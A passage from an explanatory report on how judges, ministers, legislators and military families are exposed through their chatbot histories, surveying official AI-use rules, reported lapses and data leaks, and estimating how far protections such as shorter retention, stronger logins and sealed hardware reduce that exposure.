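| UK education department (June 2026) | Ministers, special advisers, officials | No departmental information in consumer tools | Confidentiality | — | — |
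| UK Parliament (2026) | MPs and their staff | No constituents' data in tools on standard terms | Confidentiality | — | — |
| Australian government | Employees, contractors, consultants | Routine work information allowed in public tools | Confidentiality | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Australian Parliament | Users of its network | — | Confidentiality | — | Contact the cyber security team |
| US Army advice (May 2026) | Personnel and their families | Yes, mostly about home life | Adversaries piecing details together | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

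The rules about chatbots focus on keeping secrets out of them. The Army's advice describes how an adversary combines harmless details, which is how profiling works, but it covers social media and travel and does not mention chatbots. None of these documents cover a researcher who advises a ministry without a contract.

### Judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales, and their clerks and support staff, to enter only information that is already public and to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". It also tells them to use work devices and to refuse the permissions that chatbot apps ask for on a phone.

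The rule is sound, but the reason the guidance gives for it is partly wrong. The guidance says public chatbots remember whatever people type and can use it to answer other users. Text used in training can resurface, but one user can't simply ask ChatGPT for another's chats, and the known leaks mostly happened in other ways. A judge who relied on this reason might think that opting out of training had solved the problem, although the guidance does tell judges to assume that what they type will be disclosed even with their history turned off.

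The advice on deletion also fits today's chatbots badly. Judges are told to turn off chat history where they can, so that the provider does not train on their conversations and deletes them after 30 days. In ChatGPT, refusing training and deleting saved chats are now separate steps. A judge who changed only the training setting would still have three years of messages in her account.

A judge who accidentally discloses confidential information should tell her leadership judge (a senior judge with management duties) and the Judicial Office, which supports the judiciary. If the disclosure included personal data, she should also report a data incident. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists this reporting advice among the main changes in the update it announces. The procedure suits a slip about a litigant, but a judge seems unlikely to use it to report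 six months of questions about her own marriage.

In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added a short policy, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for the senior judges and administrators who decide which AI tools the courts adopt. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that it permits only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to the standard of a business contract and have web access switched off. The statement seems to bar judges from using ChatGPT at work for material already in the public domain, which the guidance on its own appears to allow.

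Judges have secure versions of Microsoft Copilot approved for their use, according to *Courts* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes ministers' answers. The same source records that the Judicial Office bought 300 licences for the fuller office version in July 2025, for leadership judges.

American federal judges have looser guidance, which the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) described in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. On 31 July 2025, a task force sent every federal judge and court employee "general, non-technical suggestions" on using, buying and securing AI tools. The guidance, which was meant to be temporary, covers the confidentiality of court data and warns against handing decisions to AI. It also encourages each court to consider which tasks its locally approved tools may do, so rules could differ between neighbouring districts.

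New York's state courts have stricter rules, set out in full in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). The rules apply to court work on any device, including a judge's own laptop. Staff may use only approved products, and only after training. They may not give a public chatbot a docket number or a party's name, or upload a court filing, even a public one, because a court might seal the record later and the copy given to the chatbot would remain.

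The list of approved products includes the free version of ChatGPT but prohibits paid subscriptions. A judge who paid for a personal plan would still be on consumer terms, so the ban has little effect on her privacy. The policy also forbids staff to use AI on court devices for personal purposes. This separates the judge's work chats from her private ones, which limits the damage if someone obtains either. But it also moves her private chats to her own phone, and the policy includes no advice about them there.

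### Ministers and civil servants

British civil servants have had rules since June 2023, when the Cabinet Office's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* told them never to enter anything into a chatbot that was classified or sensitive, or that might reveal the government's intentions before they were public. The last category covers more than secrets, because a question can reveal an intention even if every fact in it is public.

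Departments have since moved towards lists of approved tools. Only tools that government bodies have formally assured should handle government information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025), in which a minister was answering a question about DeepSeek. But the departments differ on the details:

- **Education.** Ministers, special advisers and officials are encouraged to use Microsoft Copilot Chat, and a few technical staff may use Claude. They may not put departmental information into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Education* (2026).
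- **Foreign Office.** Microsoft Copilot is the only tool it has cleared, as Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) records.
- **Work and Pensions.** This department, which runs the benefits system, used to ban ChatGPT. In May 2025 it began to let staff use any AI tool they could reach on their work devices, except DeepSeek (Civil Service World's *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* reported the change). Under DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, staff need approval before they use personal data, unpublished code or anything marked sensitive.

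The Scottish government encourages staff to try different chatbots but tells them not to share anything they wouldn't tell a member of the public, according to Civil Service World's *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT*. Foreign Office staff, by contrast, use one chatbot.

Australia is more permissive. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* allows staff to put information marked OFFICIAL, the level for routine government business, into public tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude if their agency agrees. They may not enter personal data or anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. They should also assume that whatever they enter could become public. These instructions are in tension, because most routine working papers are unpublished, and an official who really made that assumption would enter only information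 that was already public.

The classification also applies to each piece of information separately. An official could ask forty routine questions about a single port, none of which would break the rule, and leave a log showing that the government was thinking of buying it.

Australia's rules depend on who runs the chatbot. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory*, agencies may offer staff AI products from OpenAI or Anthropic, or products that run on certified hosts such as Microsoft and Google. Before offering any other product, they must assess whether a foreign state could own, control or influence the company. DeepSeek would need that assessment, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not, even though American surveillance law lets the US government demand foreigners' chats from them.

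### Legislators

Members of Britain's Parliament can use Copilot Chat through their parliamentary accounts, even for material marked "Highly Restricted", according to *Human First, AI Aware* on w4mp, a website for MPs' staff. For other tools on standard terms, w4mp advises against pasting in a constituent's email but allows analysing a public dataset. Some MPs may not know that other tools are allowed. One told the Commons in February 2026 that Copilot was "the only AI that we are allowed to use", according to Westminster Brief.

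The Parliament of Australia is stricter with its members and their staff than the Australian government is with civil servants. It tells them to enter only public information into public chatbots, and to email the cyber security team if they enter something sensitive by mistake. According to its *AI Transparency Statement*, a warning screen reminds people of these rules, and the parliamentary department monitors and logs the use of outside AI tools. The logs help the department spot mistakes, but they could also show which senator uses which chatbot and how often, even if they contain none of the text of the chats.

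In the United States, *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, includes headings such as prohibited uses, compliance and training. Each office adapts it after checking the latest guidance from House or Senate officials.

### Soldiers and their families

The US military has the most experience of warning people about details that seem harmless. The US Army's *Operations security* (2026) advises families not to post a countdown to their holiday or tag themselves at airports, and to keep out-of-office replies vague. A spy or a burglar could combine such details to work out when a house is empty. The article also recommends using a trusted VPN on public Wi-Fi, but families may find it hard to know which VPNs to trust, as the Urban VPN Proxy case showed.

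The same reasoning appears in *Information Environment*, a November 2025 audit of the Pentagon by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. It uses "digital footprint" for the traces that people's devices and online activity leave behind, and "digital profile" for what someone can assemble from many of those traces. GAO's investigators tried this themselves, using a press release about a service member who had finished sniper training to find photographs of the person's family and a date of birth.

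GAO also wrote four fictional scenarios. In one, an officer travelling to a conference installs a free game on a phone for a child to play, and the game can read the officer's location, contacts and text messages. None of the four involves a chatbot, but a chat history would give an adversary many traces of a person's activity in one place.

Three of the five Pentagon offices that GAO examined had issued policies or guidance on the problem, but all of it was narrow. For example, one memorandum bars staff from using personal email for official business that involves controlled information. It does not cover unofficial business on personal devices, such as booking a hotel for an official trip. Similarly, an officer who asked ChatGPT at home to plan a trip to an overseas base would probably not break any rule.

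An official responsible for keeping missions running also told GAO that the problem belonged to the chief information officer, whose office said it belonged to the under secretary for intelligence and security. Only two of the ten military bodies in the audit had completed all four of the security assessments that Pentagon rules require. Training was better. Of the 36 training documents the ten bodies supplied, 24 covered digital profiles, but 19 of those were about operations security. Officials in other fields, such as protection against disloyal insiders, had mostly not treated profiles as their concern. The Pentagon accepted 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations in full and the other in part.

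Pentagon officials told GAO they had limited authority over what staff do outside an operational area. That is a good reason not to ban staff from using chatbots at home, but the Pentagon can still advise them. It already issues cards explaining the safest settings for Facebook, fitness trackers and dating services, and could add one on chatbots.

### Has anyone written rules for chatbots with spies in mind?

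In autumn 2023, an opinion article in Scientific American claimed that there were no counterintelligence guidelines for chatbot users who might be vulnerable to compromise. British guidance on revealing the government's intentions already existed, but it dealt with work matters and did not bar an official from telling a chatbot about her debts.

The claim still fits the documents in the table. Australia's check on foreign ownership and Britain's restrictions on DeepSeek show that governments now consider which states could access a chatbot's data, but these measures deal with the choice of company. Neither they nor any rules in the table warn an official that an intelligence recruiter could use what she tells a chatbot about her marriage.

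Intelligence services brief their own staff in private, and may well have given them guidance on chatbots since 2023. Most judges, ministers and academics never attend those briefings, so any advice given there would not reach them.

### When officials break the rules

The best-documented lapse involves Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the US government's civilian networks. In the summer of 2025 he uploaded sensitive but unclassified files to a public version of ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception*, drawing on an investigation by Politico, reports that the uploads set off several automated security warnings. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, barred most employees from using ChatGPT but had given him permission.

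CISA said Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT was short and limited. According to The American Bazaar's *Indian American acting cyber chief accused of leaking sensitive files* (2026), the agency also said that he last used the tool in mid-July 2025 and that it is still blocked by default. An official quoted by Politico said Gottumukkala had forced the agency to give him access "and then he abused it". Senior officials reviewed what he had uploaded, and Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the agency about it.

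Gottumukkala probably didn't upload the files out of ignorance, since he ran the agency that advises others on security. The ban held for ordinary staff but not for him, although his files were probably more valuable than theirs. The warnings worked and the department found out quickly, but it might never have known if he had used his own laptop at home. The public learned of the uploads six months later from Politico. OpenAI received the files, but there is no sign that anyone outside the company did.

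Two American federal judges issued orders full of errors after using AI, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*. The reported problem was accuracy rather than a leak, though whichever tools helped to draft the orders presumably received details of the cases. Lawyers can spot an invented quotation because court orders are public, but nobody outside chambers can see that a judge pasted a sealed filing into a chatbot. The known lapses are therefore weak evidence of how often officials break confidentiality rules.

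The surveys in which officials admitted using unapproved tools suggest that rule-breaking is common, and people tend to under-report it. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many MPs use ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches. This does not necessarily break any rule, but drafting a reply to a constituent usually means pasting in the constituent's email.

### Is it better to ban chatbots or supply one?

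A ban is easy to explain, and an IT department can enforce it on the devices it manages. Banning one company's chatbot causes little disruption when staff have alternatives. An official who can't use DeepSeek can use Copilot and will hardly notice the difference. If the worry is a particular government's access to the logs, banning that country's chatbots addresses it directly.

A ban on all chatbots is harder to defend. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* states as fact, without giving figures, that restrictive policies drive "significant shadow usage", meaning that staff keep using chatbots where their employer can't see them. It advises agencies to allow access by default, with safeguards such as software that blocks uploads. Public First found that enthusiasts with few approved tools mostly log in with personal accounts, which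 gives the claim about shadow usage some support. But enthusiasts might do so at any employer, and the survey doesn't show what happened when an employer changed its policy.

Large employers have mostly stopped banning chatbots outright. Britain's work and pensions department dropped its ban. The US health department planned to make ChatGPT available in all its divisions (HHS, 2025). In February 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI service for unclassified work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

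An approved tool only keeps people off their personal accounts if it does what they need. In *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026), a senior House of Commons official describes a Copilot filter that blocks anything resembling political advocacy and stopped one MP from writing a newsletter. Politics is an MP's job, and an MP blocked by Copilot can easily use ChatGPT instead.

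Approved tools also create risks. Most MPs have Copilot Chat, which can't look things up in other Microsoft programs. The fuller version of Copilot can, and Parliament paused its rollout because of how it uses links to shared documents. For example, a committee clerk might have shared a confidential draft with the whole building in 2019 and forgotten about it. Until now, a colleague would have needed to know the draft existed to find it. With the fuller Copilot, she might see its contents in the answer to an ordinary question. Parliament is checking old permissions, and Davies reports that it hopes to have 1,000 active users by April 2027.

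Judges may also hesitate to use a managed account because they don't want the court service, which is part of the executive in England and Wales, to see their doubts about a case against the government. A judge who suspects that it can may prefer a personal account for the questions that most need protecting. A court that supplies a chatbot should therefore tell its judges exactly who can open their chats, and under what conditions.

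On balance, the better policy for work is to supply a good tool and ban only particular companies' tools. The evidence is suggestive at best, but a general ban relies on people giving up something they find useful, and Gottumukkala's case shows that even the people enforcing a ban may not do so. Employers can offer advice about private chats but can hardly enforce a rule. An official in the Pentagon's intelligence and security office told GAO that training would probably achieve more than new policies.

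## Which protections reduce the exposure, and by how much?

The hypothetical judge can make her chats harder to get or keep fewer of them. Most protective measures block only one or two of the ways someone could get the chats.

| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger login | Guessed, reused or phished passwords | Malware, extensions, breaches, courts | She could lock herself out |
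| No browser extensions | Extensions that copy chats | Everything else | Loses tools such as ad blockers |
| Temporary chats or monthly deletion | Most of the old history | Extensions; the provider's copy for about 30 days | No memory; possible conflict with duties to keep records |
| Separate accounts | One leak that exposes both work and private life | Each account's own risks | Some inconvenience |
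| Managed account | Training on work chats, by default | Administrators, records requests, private chats elsewhere | Her employer may be able to read it |
| Zero data retention | Theft or seizure of the provider's stored copy | Copying in transit; the app's own copy | Only for approved organisations |
| Model on her own machine | Providers and model hosts | Theft or search of the machine | A weaker model |
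| Sealed hardware | The provider's staff, and demands sent to the provider | Her own device; flaws in the system | Fewer features, often no record |

### Stronger login

OpenAI introduced its strictest login setting in April 2026 for people at higher risk of attack. Its announcement, *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), lists elected officials and researchers among them. The setting replaces the password with passkeys or physical security keys, which work only on the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture a working login. It also shortens login sessions, alerts users to new logins and keeps their chats out of training.

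Ordinary multifactor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, works well on average. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) found that it cut the risk of compromise for business accounts by 99.22%, and by 98.56% where the password had already leaked.

The 99% figure may not hold for the judge. More than 97% of attacks on logins are bulk password guessing, according to Microsoft data in Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), and a second factor stops nearly all of those. Someone targeting her account would use other methods. The most common way around a second factor is to infect the user's device and steal the token that keeps a browser logged in. This happens ten times as often as attacks using fake login pages. Such malware infected 11.1 million machines in 2025, according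 to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*. OpenAI's setting doesn't prevent the theft, but it limits how long the token works.

Account recovery is another weak point. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) describes tests of 71 websites, many of which let anyone who controlled the user's mailbox switch off the second factor. OpenAI's setting turns off recovery by email and text message, but a judge who loses her passkeys and recovery keys may lose the account for good, and a recovery key takes 48 hours to work. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the setting is unavailable for accounts that an employer manages, so the safety of a work account depends on the court's own login system.

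### Browser extensions

Removing every browser extension closes the route that Urban VPN Proxy used, and similar cases have followed. *Шпион в браузере* (Gaidamashko, July 2026, in Russian) reported that Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, a Chrome extension with about 100,000 users that promised to improve their prompts, had secretly taken chats from nine AI services. Researchers have also shown that one extension could take over the AI features in five browser products and, in some demonstrations, reach the user's files (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*, 2026).

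If the judge wants to keep her ad blocker or password manager, she could open the chatbot in a second browser profile with no extensions, because Chrome normally runs an extension only in the profile where the user added it. Neither removing extensions nor using a separate profile helps if the computer itself has malware.

### Temporary chats and short retention

A temporary chat protects the judge from someone who gets into her account, and private modes kept chats from outside companies in the tracker tests. The provider still keeps a copy for a while, and a browser extension can also copy the chat.

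She could also use ordinary chats and delete them once a month. At the end of a month, OpenAI might hold nearly two months of messages, the current month's in her account and the previous month's awaiting erasure.

Both habits make the chatbot less useful, because she has to explain her circumstances again and can't return to a good answer unless she saved it elsewhere.

Deleting chats can also be unlawful. An official's work chats may be public records, and American courts can penalise a litigant who destroys relevant evidence once a lawsuit is likely. The judge has a custody dispute, so she should ask her lawyer before she deletes anything relevant to it. Monthly deletion is easier to defend if she began it before the dispute, but she may still have to suspend it.

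### Separate and managed accounts

Suppose the judge splits her 6,000 messages evenly between a work account and a private one, and a thief is as likely to get into each as into the original account. The number of messages she can expect to lose stays the same, because she now has two chances of losing 3,000 instead of one chance of losing 6,000. But a thief who gets into one account sees only her work or only her private life, and will find it harder to connect the sleeping pills with the trial. An official with separate accounts would also have fewer private messages to sort through after a records request. The two accounts need different recovery mailboxes, or one stolen mailbox could open both.

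A managed account suits a judge's work chats because it has better data terms and the court can set how long the chats are kept. She shouldn't put her private chats there, because an administrator might read them.

### Zero data retention

The judge can't turn on zero data retention for her own ChatGPT account. OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

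Organisations with a no-retention promise should still check which features their apps use. OpenAI's promise doesn't cover several features, including those that store files and saved conversations, where text stays until someone deletes it. After written notice, OpenAI may also keep and review a particular customer's flagged text if it needs to investigate a severe risk. Such promises also did not stop the intruders whom Dragos caught copying requests at model hosts.

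In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the prompts stay on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type of misuse but doesn't see the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system in which customers can encrypt the monitoring data with their own keys. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers who keep the data in their own cloud account pay the cloud company for storage.

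These systems move the log but don't eliminate it. A ministry that adopted one would store its staff's prompts itself, so it would have to protect them from theft and might have to search them when a journalist requested records.

### A model on her own machine

If the judge ran a model on her own computer, her questions would not go to a provider or model host. Models small enough for a laptop are weaker than the best commercial ones, but good enough to tidy a letter. The log would be only as safe as the computer, so a thief who took the computer might get everything. She might also still have to hand over relevant chats in the custody case.

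A judge, official or researcher should choose a program that only chats. IBM warns that AI agents can contain stored logins for other services, and it points to the poor security reputation of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines.

A local model can also help remove personal details from text before it goes to a stronger chatbot. OpenAI released one that anyone can download and that finds names and bank account numbers so that users can remove them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It could keep a witness's name out of a prompt, but it couldn't disguise a dispute whose facts match a published case.

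### Sealed hardware

NEAR AI is one of several services that run the model inside sealed hardware, called an enclave, to hide chats from the operator. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a version that works like this:

1. The user's device and the enclave agree on a new secret key.
2. The enclave proves that it is genuine hardware running in its protected mode.
3. The device encrypts the message so that only the enclave can open it.
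4. The enclave runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

They argue that other ways of hiding text from a server either make the answers worse or take at least thousands of times as long.

Apple and Google use sealed hardware for AI features on phones and other devices. The judge could also use two chatbots that rely on it, Incognito Chat and Confer. Meta launched Incognito Chat in WhatsApp in May 2026, and Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports its promise that nobody, including Meta, can see the conversations. Confer, from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, encrypts chats with a key that stays on the user's device, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

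Independent reviewers have found serious mistakes in such systems. The security company Trail of Bits audited the technology behind Incognito Chat before Meta launched it, and *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. One would have let a malicious Meta employee load code that copied messages while the enclave still appeared genuine. Another would have let someone who had broken into one enclave reuse its proof of identity indefinitely on a fake server that users' phones would trust. Meta fixed 16 problems fully and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work, but that other companies are likely to make the same mistakes.

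Ten consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They found a timing flaw that could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of many users mixes together, and says fuller outside checks will come later. Apple already publishes the software its servers run so that outsiders can inspect it, and promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to do the same for the servers it now uses in Google's data centres. Confer publishes its code, but heise online could not establish which AI model the service uses (*Confer*).

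A good review doesn't guarantee safety, since a flaw in the software inside the enclave can let an intruder in, as happened at NEAR AI. Still, sealed hardware is the only measure in the table that lets the judge ask a large model a private question without the provider seeing it. The protection makes the chat less useful to her, though. According to Jungco (2026), in *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, Incognito Chat is temporary and handles only text, so she couldn't upload her custody papers or come back to the conversation.

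ChatGPT doesn't hide chats from OpenAI in this way, though the company has said its long-term plans include encrypting messages on the user's device. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that full encryption would break features such as memory, which require OpenAI to have access to the chats.

### What the measures do for 6,000 messages

Nobody has measured how often judges' chat logs leak, so every percentage in this table is an assumption. The protections are a stronger login, no browser extensions, and never using the share button.

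| Route | Chance per year without measures | Chance per year with measures |
|---|---|---|
| Account theft | 1% | 0.2% |
| Browser extension | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Breach at a company holding the chats | 1% | 1% |
| Disclosure to a court | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Accidental sharing | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The 1% figure for account theft is hard to check. IBM's count of stolen ChatGPT logins suggests about 0.04%, but it misses people who log in through Google or Apple, as IT Brew notes. In February 2025 a criminal claimed to have more than 20 million accounts, which, if true, would equal about 2.5% of ChatGPT's later weekly user count.

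If the five risks are independent, meaning that one leak doesn't make another more likely, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 minus the chance of avoiding all five:

1 − (0.99 × 0.985 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995) = 0.044, or 4.4%

Without the measures, the risk is about 4.4% a year, or about 20% over five years (1 − 0.956⁵). With them, it falls to about 1.9% a year, or 9% over five years.

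If a leak exposes the whole log, the expected number of messages exposed in a year is the annual chance of a leak multiplied by the number of messages in the log. The judge wrote 6,000 messages in 36 months, so a log that keeps only the last 30 days contains about 167.

| What she does | Chance of a leak in a year | Messages in the log | Expected messages exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4% | 6,000 | 265 |
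| Measures only | 1.9% | 6,000 | 113 |
| 30-day retention only | 4.4% | 167 | 7 |
| Both | 1.9% | 167 | 3 |

Keeping less of the chat log reduces the exposure far more than making a leak less likely. A short retention period makes the log 36 times smaller, however it leaks. The measures that make a leak less likely cut its chance by only a little more than half, because the user can do little about a breach or a court order, which make up most of the remaining risk.

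The number of messages is a crude measure of harm, though, since one message about the pills could be enough for a blackmailer. At the rate Zaman and Hoque found among their donors, the judge has about 36 high-risk conversations in three years, or one a month. If they fall at random, a 30-day log has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. Short retention alone therefore lowers the yearly risk that a damaging conversation is exposed only from 4.4% to about 2.8%, while the measures alone lower it to 1.9% and both together to about 1.2%. Short retention protects her better against someone building up a picture of her over years than against someone who needs a single secret.

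### Testing the assumptions

An extension left installed for a year could take about 2,000 messages, however soon they are deleted. Allowing for that raises the figure for 30-day retention alone from 7 to about 35, and the figure for both protections from 3 to about 5. Checking her extensions is the most valuable thing she can do after shortening the log.

The risks may also be correlated. If the same careless habits or the same thief caused every leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year could be as low as the largest single risk, which is 1.5% without the measures and 1% with them. The expected number of exposed messages would then be 90 without any measures and about 2 with all of them.

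Correlation is more dangerous when one event, such as a trial that a foreign government cares about, raises all the risks at once. If each risk were ten times as likely that year, an unprotected judge would have a 38% chance of a leak and could expect to lose about 2,270 messages. With the measures and short retention, the chance would be 18% and the expected loss about 30 messages.

The estimate changes more if the provider promises deletion but keeps everything, whether secretly or under a court order like the one OpenAI received in 2025. An account thief still couldn't see the deleted chats, but a breach or a court order could reveal them, and the expected number exposed would rise from 3 to about 90 a year. With a 10% chance of this failure, the figure is about 12, which is four times the original estimate but still far below the 113 she would face if she relied on the measures and kept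 everything.

Only the judge can keep a message out of the log without relying on someone else's promise, by not typing it or by using a model that runs on her own machine.

### After a suspected leak

If the judge gets an alert about a login she doesn't recognise, the order of her next steps matters:

1. **Switch to a clean device.** If malware stole her login, it will also steal a new password that she types on the same computer.
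2. **Record what she can see.** She should photograph the list of active sessions and keep any threatening message, since both may disappear.
3. **Secure the mailbox, then the chatbot.** Someone who controls her email may be able to reset everything else.
4. **End every session.** A new password may not remove a thief who is already logged in. ChatGPT's security settings let users log out everywhere, and OpenAI advises people in its stricter programme to replace their recovery keys if someone else may have them.
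5. **Close the other routes.** She should remove extensions, withdraw shared links and disconnect linked services such as her calendar.
6. **Work out what the thief could have read.** This means saving a copy of the history somewhere safe before she deletes anything, and asking her lawyer whether she may delete it.

If a judge's exposed chat log contained confidential court material, she should quickly tell whoever her court's rules require, because the parties may need to know and a colleague may have to take over the case. If it contained only private matters, there may be no rule requiring a report, but telling a senior judge or a security officer is still wise, because a blackmailer has less leverage over her once the people she wants to hide something from already know it.

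A blackmail threat that quotes none of the recipient's messages may be a bluff. The recipient should take it to the police without replying or paying, because even if they paid, they couldn't check that the blackmailer had destroyed the copy.

If the leak happened at a provider or model host, changing her password won't recover text someone has already copied. She can ask the company which of her chats it held and for what dates. She should also replace any password or access key she ever pasted into a chat, because the thieves Dragos caught started trying them within hours.
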